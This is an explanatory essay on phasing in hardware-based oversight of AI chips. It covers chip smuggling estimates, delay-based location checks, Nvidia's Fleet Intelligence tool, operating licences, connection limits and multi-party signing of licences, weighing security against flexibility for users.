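# Phasing in stronger oversight requirements for AI chips: security against tampering and flexibility for users

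## What is being phased in, and why not all at once

AI chips are high-performance processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. Researchers and legislators now also want the chips to provide evidence of which country they are in, report how much computing they do, or be unable to run without permission. Few people propose requiring all of this at once, and most plans introduce the requirements in phases. In each phase, one set of requirements applies to one set of chips until stronger or wider requirements take effect.

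### Why governments look to chips

A government has few ways to influence who builds powerful AI systems. Chips are physical, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms in seconds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is better suited to regulation: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and regulators can count the operations that chips perform. Very few firms are involved in making the chips. ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Rules that bind these firms reach nearly every advanced AI chip.

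Export controls are the main rules of this kind so far. They require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain destinations. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Commerce began controlling advanced chips in October 2022 and widened the rules a year later. Since then, the restrictions have alternately tightened and loosened. By December 2026 the Trump administration was allowing case-by-case sales to China of the H200, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

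All of this applies at the moment of sale, and officials see very little afterwards. A legally sold chip can then be diverted, which means it moves to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that many chips pass through a distributor and then one of numerous small resellers before they reach a customer, and that under US law the original seller answers for a later diversion only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Sellers may not ignore warning signs, but that duty is weak once goods have changed hands twice. Exporters also check buyers against the Entity List, a BIS roster of blacklisted organisations, but a smuggler can easily get round it by setting up a shell company. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by the Center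 for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, a new shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most to set up, while investigators can need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

Nobody knows how many chips have gone this way. The best estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s) smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch started from indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000. Two cases, one from an indictment and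 one from a press investigation, account for about nine-tenths of that. Epoch then had to guess what share of all smuggling has come to light. Its median guess is a quarter, but it allows anything from 10% to 80%, and this one assumption accounts for much of the uncertainty in the estimate.

An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025) put the figure for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, close to Epoch's 169,000 for the same year. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch borrowed part of its model from CNAS. Trade statistics give a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. So "hundreds of thousands" is probably right, but any more precise figure is a careful guess.

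### The terms

Verification means giving another party evidence it can check about a chip's identity, location or use. A household electricity meter similarly lets the supplier check how much power the household used. Avellar and Grunewald define verification more strictly, as determining "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has broken the rules. Some of their ten methods barely meet that definition, such as checking export documents, whose effectiveness they rate as low.

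Permissioning makes a chip's operation depend on an authorisation that someone else can grant or withhold. A prepaid electricity meter works similarly, cutting off the power when the credit runs out. On a chip, the equivalent of credit would be an operating licence, a signed digital authorisation that covers a limited time or amount of computation. Without a valid licence, the chip would stop or slow down.

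Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device, and the manufacturer can update it after sale. Home internet routers get such updates, often without the owner noticing. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware or software it runs. CNAS notes that many video games rely on something similar, using a small security module in the player's computer to help prevent cheating. Attestation alone does not establish where a chip is. That requires another measurement, such as the time a signed reply takes to arrive.

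A tamper-evident product, such as a medicine bottle with a seal, shows traces of interference that an inspector can find. A tamper-resistant product, such as a safe, makes interference difficult. A safe's rating means little without the tools and the number of minutes it covers, and "tamper-resistant" likewise means little unless the attacker is specified. A "tamper-proof" product, like a safe that nobody could ever open, is an ideal, although designers and policymakers use the term freely.

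### Three dials

"Stronger requirements" can mean three different things, and a phase can change any of them without touching the others.

- Function: what the chip must do. It might answer a location check, report its use, or refuse to run without a licence.
- Attacker: how capable an opponent the mechanism must withstand. Ansari separates commercial firms, which would mostly attack firmware and software; well-funded private groups, which could disturb a chip's voltage or work out its secrets from its power consumption; and states with semiconductor laboratories.
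- Coverage: which chips, which users and which places the requirement applies to.

Suppose countries A and B both require every exported H100 to answer a location check once a day. Country A accepts any mechanism that a company cannot defeat by altering the firmware. Country B requires a mechanism that holds against a laboratory that can open the package and extract the chip's secret key. The two rules cover the same chips and require the same function, but because they assume different attackers, country A may need only a software update while country B may have to wait for new hardware.

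Nvidia recently moved to widen the coverage of an oversight tool without adding functions or making it more resistant to attack. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia had introduced the tool in 2025, and it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

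Some requirements can also be strengthened faster than others. A regulator can widen coverage just by changing the rules, at least on paper. New functions can sometimes be added through firmware updates. Resistance to a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the chip mostly has to be built in during manufacturing.

### Two kinds of flexibility

Flexibility has two senses in these debates, and people switch between them. Operational flexibility is the freedom of the people who run the chips to move, repair, reconnect, resell, isolate and use them without delay or outside approval. A data-centre manager who wants to shift a rack to another building this weekend cares about this kind. Rule flexibility is the rule-maker's ability to change what a chip checks or permits without replacing the hardware, which matters to a regulator whose limit on computation has gone out of date.

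Engineers treat flexibility in the rules and flexibility for users as separate goals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes FlexHEG, a proposed design that seals an AI chip together with a small processor that checks the chip's compliance. One goal of the design is to let the rules change, but only when enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorised the update. Separate goals for the user are low added cost and power, rare false alarms, and room for regular maintenance. CNAS gives another example of flexible rules, a cap on high-speed connections between chips that the exporter could adjust later, so that regulators need not lock one approach into a whole generation of hardware.

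If an authority can change a chip's rules remotely, the owner is less sure what the chip will be able to do next year. Requiring many approvals for each change protects the owner but slows the authority down.

The *Appendixes* to physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) outline how the United States could cap the computation that goes into AI systems. The last domestic step, after registration and reporting duties, is a gradual tightening of the rules that should make possible "both more secure and more flexible oversight and permissioning". This claim is central to the subject because it contradicts the common assumption that every gain in security reduces flexibility, but Aguirre does not explain how both could improve. He applies "flexible" to the oversight, so he probably means flexibility in the rules, though users will also want to know how much flexibility they would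 have.

There is a decent argument that making chips more secure could also allow more flexibility. CNAS argues that officials apply export controls to all buyers, including harmless ones, because they cannot tell who holds the chips after export. Better evidence would let them relax the rules for buyers who can show where their chips are. In October 2023 BIS asked for proposals along these lines, with exemptions for chips whose hardware limits the training of large models. However, if chips need a licence to run, a data centre could stop working because someone withholds it. The open question is whether later phases can make chips harder to tamper with while also increasing freedom, and whether rule-makers, users or both would gain it.

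### Reasons to go in steps

Much of the hardware does not exist yet. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. Inspectors can visit a data centre today, and software that checks a chip's location over the network needs engineering but no new science. A trustworthy on-chip counter of computation and a switch that disables a chip when its licence expires both still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the counter, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. A government that required the counter now could not enforce the requirement for years unless it was willing to halt sales.

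Millions of chips are also already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them and only about 15% to a particular facility. Firmware updates can add required functions to some legacy chips (those sold before a requirement took effect). Aguirre expects many of his requirements to be met this way, but he adds that durable solutions need later generations of hardware. Other chips lack the necessary security features, so regulators have to rely on inspections or on equipment outside the chip.

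Existing protections on AI chips mostly keep cloud customers who share machines from seeing one another's data. They are largely untested against the threat in export enforcement, where the person with physical possession of the chip may be the attacker. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms typically do not defend against a well-resourced attacker in that position, and that rushed designs may force acute trade-offs between security and usability. Flaws discovered in a location check would do much less harm than flaws discovered in a switch that can turn off a hospital's computing.

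Finally, industry has resisted, though less uniformly than its public letters suggest. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking duties in the Chip Security Act, a US bill against diversion, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account. The representatives put nothing in writing, so this is only Foster's recollection, but Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026 is consistent with it.

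Permissioning seems to face firmer resistance than verification. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a location check needs neither, though Nvidia fears that any tracking will make foreign customers trust it less. Ansari expects many governments that import chips to refuse a system that lets another country switch off their computers. Starting with verification would at least postpone the dispute over permissioning.

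### The reason not to

The main argument against phasing is that smugglers may easily evade a weak first stage. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, applies this argument to the March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill would accept any one of several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits, and an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. In a 2026 case, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro went further, showing inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of machines already in China. Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check need not be impossible to evade, provided it makes evasion more expensive, and that officials can layer several checks. That seems right for smugglers motivated by profit, but it is less reassuring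 when the buyer is a state that will pay almost any price.

The weak stage may also become permanent. Once companies have paid for one system and legislators have claimed credit for it, the pressure for a better one could fade, and Ansari worries that a false sense of security would delay stronger designs. No chip regime is old enough to confirm this prediction. But waiting has drawbacks even if everyone keeps their promises. Governments can impose hardware requirements because so few firms make advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them. Every chip sold during a weak first stage also becomes a legacy chip in the next stage.

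## The first stage: checking where chips are

Checking location is the usual first step because a rough answer is good enough. To enforce export controls, officials need to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China, not which building it is in. GPS is poorly suited to this because satellite signals often do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites researchers who built a working GPS attack for about $200. Internet addresses are no safer, since an owner can route traffic through another country for even less. IAPS favours delay-based location verification, which uses the time a signal takes to reach the chip and come back.

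### Timing a signal

The check has four steps.

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number, the challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and records how long the exchange took.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

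The challenge must be new each time, or a smuggler could record valid replies in advance and play them back from a computer next to the landmark. The signature stops a different machine from answering in the chip's place. Most AI chips cannot run this exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. An anonymous follow-up to the IAPS paper, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, warns that this processor must not be able to copy the chip's key.

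Let *d* be the distance between landmark and chip, *v* the speed of the signal, *T* the round-trip time and *p* the time the chip spends processing the challenge. The signal covers the distance twice, so *T* is at least *p* + 2*d*/*v*. Rearranging gives the upper bound:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Suppose a landmark in Singapore measures a round trip of 10 ms, after subtracting the processing time. The signal took 5 ms each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away if it travelled through fibre. A smuggler might use a faster radio or satellite link, but even light in a vacuum covers only 1,500 km in 5 ms. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A round trip from there would take at least 26 ms through fibre, or 17 ms at the speed of light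 in a vacuum. The measurement is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but a regulator worried about China does not need that precision.

It is safest for the regulator to subtract only the shortest processing time in which the chip could sign, or nothing at all. If the regulator subtracts 4 ms and the chip signs in 1 ms, the distance bound is 300 km too small at fibre speed.

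An owner can delay a chip's reply, but that does not help a smuggler. If a chip in Shenzhen waits an extra 20 ms before answering, the round trip grows from 26 to 46 ms and the bound from 2,600 to 4,600 km, so the circle still includes Shenzhen. A virtual private network, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, does not help either. A computer in Singapore can receive the challenge quickly, but it does not hold the key, so it has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that very slow replies could also prompt an investigation, because the range of possible locations may span the whole globe.

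This protection applies to the upper bound but not to every use of the measurements. Some systems estimate the chip's position by combining the delays from several landmarks, and an owner might be able to shift that estimate by delaying some replies more than others. A regulator who only wants to rule out China can avoid this problem by checking whether the circles around the landmarks exclude it.

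The bound also holds only if the key stays inside the chip. A smuggler who copied the key to a computer in Singapore would pass every check. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and is difficult to remove.

### When the answer is inconclusive

The delay in a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be, so only a short delay proves that it is near. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a reply could in theory return in 3 ms. If the local network takes a detour and the reply needs 30 ms, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, and the regulator can't rule out Shenzhen even though the chip is where it should be.

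Detours like this are common. In one example from IAPS, data travels from Moscow to New York by way of St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. After some experiments with real delay measurements, IAPS concluded that a test based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to confirm the location of chips that are where their owners say they are in more than half of cases.

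Regulators can reduce this problem by renting servers close to the chips, preferably with direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use. The follow-up paper recommends extra landmarks near the borders of restricted countries. Each landmark would take about 20 measurements and keep the shortest, because congestion can only add time. Officials would then compare results over hours or days and investigate only if suspicious readings persisted.

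The system could also be calibrated using measurements between landmarks, whose locations are known. These measurements show how far data usually travels in a given time on local networks. The follow-up paper proposes a curve that sets a maximum distance for each delay, high enough to cover about 95% of the measurements. This gives tighter bounds and clears more chips whose owners report their location truthfully, but the bounds are statistical rather than based on a law of physics.

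A smuggler could exploit the gap between the calibrated and physical bounds. Suppose calibration shows that data in the region usually covers no more than 60 km per millisecond of round-trip time, well below the physical limit of 100 km in fibre. A smuggler in Shenzhen who leases a direct private line might get a reply to Singapore in 27 ms. The calibrated system would place the chip within 1,620 km of Singapore, wrongly ruling out Shenzhen, while the physical bound of 2,700 km would not. The follow-up paper argues that such lines take money and expertise, and that investigators may spot them by tracing the data's route. IAPS is more cautious and accepts that moderately advanced attackers could manipulate the method. A sensible compromise would be to use the calibrated bound for routine screening and the physical one for high-risk customers.

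IAPS also sorts potential cheats by how much they mind being caught. A large American technology company minds a great deal, a shell company will spend substantial money on evasion but still wants to stay hidden, and a hostile state may not care. Delay checks therefore seem most useful against shell companies.

The follow-up paper cites research that located machines to within about 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States, using 450. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, claims a precision of about 50 miles. This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Gdansk in Poland from Kaliningrad in Russia, which are only about 100 km apart. The cited research concerned other machines on the internet, and there is less public evidence for AI chips, although Transformer reports a successful demonstration on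 Nvidia's H100s.

### Inspections, video and declarations

Officials or auditors can also check a location without timing signals. They can visit the data centre, ask the operator to walk through it with a camera, or accept a signed declaration that the chips are still there.

| Method | Cost | Before installation | Data centre cut off from the internet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High: staff and travel for every visit | Possible in a warehouse | Works | Shows one day only; operators can prepare |
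| Remote video | Lower than a visit | Possible in a warehouse | Works if the site allows a camera and an outside link | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Company declaration | Little to sign, more if someone counts the chips | Possible | Works | Depends on the signatory's honesty |
| Delay-based check | Low, with little extra for each chip | None | Does not work | Slow networks; sites near borders |

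Avellar and Grunewald, whose report IAPS also published, would reserve site visits for high-risk exports because visits are labour-intensive. They suggest that one way to layer the methods is to run delay checks all the time and follow up anomalies with a video call or a visit. They argue this partly because BIS is short of money. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, and they doubt that even this would be enough. Exporters could do some of the checking themselves, and independent auditors could do more, but the United States has no system for accrediting such auditors.

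Delay checks cannot locate a chip before it is installed. A chip in a crate has no power and no connection, so it cannot respond to a challenge, and a smuggler can send it from the warehouse straight to China. Landmarks will never receive a response from that chip, but a missing response can suggest smuggling only if someone has a list of chips that should be responding and a date by which each should have started. IAPS therefore recommends combining location checks with a central registry of chips and their owners. The follow-up paper adds a duty to report when chips are resold or taken out of service, so that legitimate absences are not mistaken for smuggling.

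Some data centres are cut off from the internet for security, so delay checks from outside cannot reach them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits for these sites. A regulator would have to decide who may use audits instead, because otherwise a smuggler could claim to run an isolated data centre.

### What the checks cost

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only, delay-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The forecast was for a modest system that would check only whether chips were outside restricted countries. A low figure is plausible because the system can use rented servers, and research cited by AI Frontiers suggests that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, also did not think the necessary update would take Nvidia much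 work.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a more recent report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares the options. Tavenner (2026) discusses the report with Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?* According to Infobae, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, CSET concluded in September 2026 that the signal-based option was the cheapest. MIT Technology Review also considered that option the hardest to evade.

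Signals would be cheaper than inspections because, once the landmarks are running, checking another thousand chips costs very little, whereas inspectors have to travel to every new site. Signals would also be cheaper than declarations. A signature costs almost nothing, but a declaration is presumably worth having only if someone has counted the chips first, and counting takes staff. CSET's finding is a ranking, so it supports the view that signals are relatively cheap but doesn't confirm the $1 million figure. Cheap measurements also don't make enforcement cheap, because investigators still have to follow up on every suspicious result.

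### Nvidia's voluntary phase-in

Nvidia has begun to phase in location checks before being legally required to. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional software update that would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for older models.

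The product that emerged, Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a tool for managing data centres. A small program on the customer's servers collects data on temperature, power, faults, use and the location of each chip, and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. The management features gave customers a reason to install it unrelated to export controls. It was optional at first, and for that reason Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling.

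On 11 May 2026, Nvidia made the tool generally available and published the code of the program customers install, so that outsiders can audit it. The service is free and works with Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) as well as the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). However, TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool provides attestation only for the two newer generations. The demonstration mentioned above required H100s to sign statements about their identity, so this seems to be a limit of the tool and not of the chip. Without signatures from H100s, an auditor has to trust whatever the customer's server reports about them.

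In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring computing providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware). Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gave providers some incentive to enrol. Everyone else could still decline, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the tool.

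Nvidia then announced the requirement for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, prepared to answer questions in Congress about how the company's chips had reached China. In the same announcement, Nvidia promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, to apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips worldwide, and to appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to the board.

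The requirement is still vague. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how audits would establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no penalty for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell them more chips, which would be a strong threat while supply is short, but it has not committed to doing so.

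The tool also covers only 100,000 processors, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the worldwide count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, although that count includes other companies' chips. The new requirement will raise the share, but it applies only to neoclouds. Tom's Hardware mentions an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that found restricted processors had also reached China through research initiatives and shell companies. Such buyers might never fall under a rule for cloud providers.

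*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, calling the new US rules "another hurdle" for honest customers. But he also said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval to buy chips. This modestly supports the idea that better evidence can earn customers easier access, though Rudometkin was describing a hope, not an offer from the US government.

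### Locating a chip does not stop it

A successful check shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without importing any chips, which is why the Commerce Department has written separate rules on remote access.

A failed check also doesn't disable the chip. Jacobs notes that Nvidia may see its chips appear in a forbidden region but cannot disable them through Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia designed the tool this way partly to allay fears of a backdoor. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act would likewise reveal where chips are but provide no way to deactivate smuggled ones.

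Officials would have to act on the evidence by other means, such as tracing the reseller, prosecuting people within their reach and blocking future sales to the buyer. This takes investigators, whom BIS lacks, and a chip in Shenzhen would keep running in the meantime. When Representative Bill Foster described his plans to Reuters in 2025, he distinguished rules that would track chips from rules that would prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to propose operating licences for advanced chips in 2027.

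## The second stage: chips that need permission to run

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip that stops unless it has recently received permission to continue, in the form of an operating licence. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down. An ordinary remote off switch might not stop a smuggled chip, because the smuggler could block the command to stop by disconnecting the chip from the internet and shielding it from radio signals.

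Operating licences for chips have commercial precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points to Intel, which sells server processors with features that customers can activate later. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) compares operating licences to the product licences that unlock paid software. These examples show that hardware can check a licence, but not that the check would withstand a determined attacker. Intel's customers have much less reason to break it than a government that cannot buy AI chips legally.

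### How an operating licence works

CNAS and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, both proposed operating licences for AI chips in January 2024. RAND's working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, divides the system into a licence, a meter that tracks use, and an action that limits the chip when the licence runs out (summarised in O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). In the version with the strongest protection against reuse, these parts fit together as follows.

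1. The chip generates a random number and sends it out, with its own identity, as a request for permission.
2. The owner passes the request to the authority that issues licences, such as a regulator.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence with its secret key. The licence is valid only for that chip and that random number, and it states an allowance, such as one day of running time or a fixed number of calculations.
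4. The chip checks the signature and the number. If both are right, it adds the allowance to its balance.
5. The chip reduces the balance as it works. At zero it stops, or slows down, until it receives another licence.

The random number does the same job as the challenge in a location check, except that the chip produces it. Because the number is new each time, an owner cannot reuse an old licence or use one chip's licence on another. Petrie suggests 128-bit numbers. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number would match an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

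In a location check the chip holds the secret key, but with operating licences the authority holds it. The chip needs only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so nobody can forge a licence by reading out what is stored on a chip. A smuggler could still try to alter the chip so that it skips the licence check, and anyone who stole the authority's key could license any smuggled chip.

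Designers also have to decide what a chip does when its permission runs out. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats, because it disrupts other work on the same system, and calls for hardware that can limit AI work by degrees. O'Gara and colleagues mention that an unlicensed chip could lose just one ability, such as fast transfers to memory. If a hospital's renewal arrived late, its computers would then slow down rather than stop. But slow chips are still useful in large numbers. A smuggler with 10,000 chips running at a tenth of their normal speed has roughly the computing power of 1,000 chips at full speed.

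### Licences without a network connection

The chip checks the licence and counts down by itself, so it does not need a live connection to the regulator. Researchers call this offline licensing. The owner of an isolated data centre could email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and carry the signed licences back on a storage device. Licensing can therefore work at sites where delay-based location checks cannot.

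James Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version simple enough to add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence has a serial number, which replaces the fresh request. The chip stores the highest number it has used and rejects any licence whose number is not higher. Each licence allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie chose cycles because they closely track running time and every AI chip can already count them. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last almost six days at two billion cycles per second.

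Numbered licences suit isolated sites because, once the regulator has the chips' identities, data only has to go into the site. With fresh requests, someone has to bring new data out for every renewal, and Petrie acknowledges that this could raise fears of leaks. A chip can also store several numbered licences in advance, so a late delivery does not interrupt its work.

An owner can stockpile licences and keep running chips after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more. O'Gara and colleagues propose a secure clock on the chip so that unused licences expire.

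The chip also needs a record of used licences that its owner cannot roll back. One secure option is a row of tiny fuses that the chip burns one by one, but Petrie guesses that an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and burned one for each licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years. The hardware may therefore rule out short licences on existing chips.

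Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that existing chips could support licensing within a year. Nvidia's public documentation implies that the H100 has the most important security features, but doesn't show how much protected memory is free. Petrie sounds far more optimistic than Ansari, who cites the absence of working prototypes for on-chip counters. This is partly because Petrie's firmware only counts clock cycles, and he accepts that an attacker with expensive equipment might defeat it, whereas Ansari is assessing trustworthy counts of calculations. But Petrie also made his estimates without the manufacturers' design details, so his schedule is best read as a lower bound.

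### Limiting computation and connections

A licence measured in clock cycles is close to a time limit. Other meters would let a regulator target particular kinds of work. O'Gara and colleagues list several from the RAND paper, including arithmetic operations, transfers to memory, energy use, and data exchanged with other chips, which is a sign of training or running a model across many chips at once. H100s already keep counts of this kind for finding faults and improving performance, but users can reset them, which a licensing meter would have to prevent.

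A limit on each chip's calculations does not translate easily into a limit on a model, though counting calculations seems the natural choice because laws use the same unit. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together they would reach 10²⁵ in about 12 days, with each chip performing 10²¹. A chip that spent those 12 days answering customers' questions at full speed would perform the same number, so it is impossible to tell from one chip's count whether it took part in a large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that an operator could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit.

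One possible solution is FlexHEG, which is still only a design for sealing a chip together with a compliance processor. Each processor would attach a receipt to the results it passes on, recording how much computation went into them. Adding up the receipts would give the total computation used for the finished model. According to the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), the processor could enforce rules on both the type and the size of a computation. This would give regulators much more flexibility than a simple counter.

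Regulators could also limit which chips can exchange data with each other at high speed. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips in constant communication, so a chip restricted to a small group can contribute little to it. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to impose this limit.

- With a fixed set, someone assembles the chips into a group, and each chip works at high speed only with the others on the group's list.
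- With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data, and a regulator can raise or lower the number it may connect to.

The fixed set is awkward for operators because chips in large clusters fail regularly, and researchers have not settled how to update the list securely after a replacement. The adjustable cap gives the regulator and the operator more flexibility, but attackers could target its update mechanism.

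Technical progress is weakening both. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 research from Google DeepMind in which large-scale training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the connection speed it previously needed. A smuggler also might not have to tamper with every chip, because a few altered ones could pass data between groups that are supposed to be separate. Time or computation licences avoid that weakness because every chip needs its own. Connection limits therefore look more useful as an addition to licences than as a substitute.

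### Who signs

Whoever holds the signing key can stop other people's computers by not signing new licences. Petrie argues that chip manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. Manufacturers could still deliver licences that a regulator has signed.

A chip could also require signatures from several authorities. Petrie mentions requiring two-thirds of an approved group to sign as one possible rule. If a chip needed signatures from any two of three governments, a thief would have to steal two keys to forge a licence, and no single government could stop the chip or license a smuggled one.

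The exact rule for how many authorities must sign has a large effect on reliability. Suppose each of three authorities is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. A chip that needs all three signatures would be unable to get a licence about 3% of the time. A chip that needs any two would fail about 0.03% of the time, compared with 1% for a chip that relies on a single authority. Requiring two of three therefore improves both security and reliability, but it depends on agreement about who the three are, which may be the harder problem. A country that imports chips gains little protection if two governments it distrusts hold the keys it needs.

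Losing the keys would be as serious as having them stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft would not expose every chip.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

A firmware licence relies on a few security features, and an attacker who defeats one may unlock the whole chip. Petrie's embedded off-switches would instead be thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own balance. It also controls a minor but essential function, such as a switch that sends data left or right. If the balance reaches zero, the function stops and the chip produces faulty results. An attacker would have to disable most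 of the blocks without damaging the functions they control, and how difficult that is depends on the attacker's equipment.

The blocks would take up very little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Licensing each block separately would require more communication. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That makes two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 per second, compared with 23 per second if each chip needed only one licence at a time. A large online service could handle that rate, but most regulators have never run one. Petrie also warns that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate users from running their chips, and that leading chip designers would have to do substantial design work.

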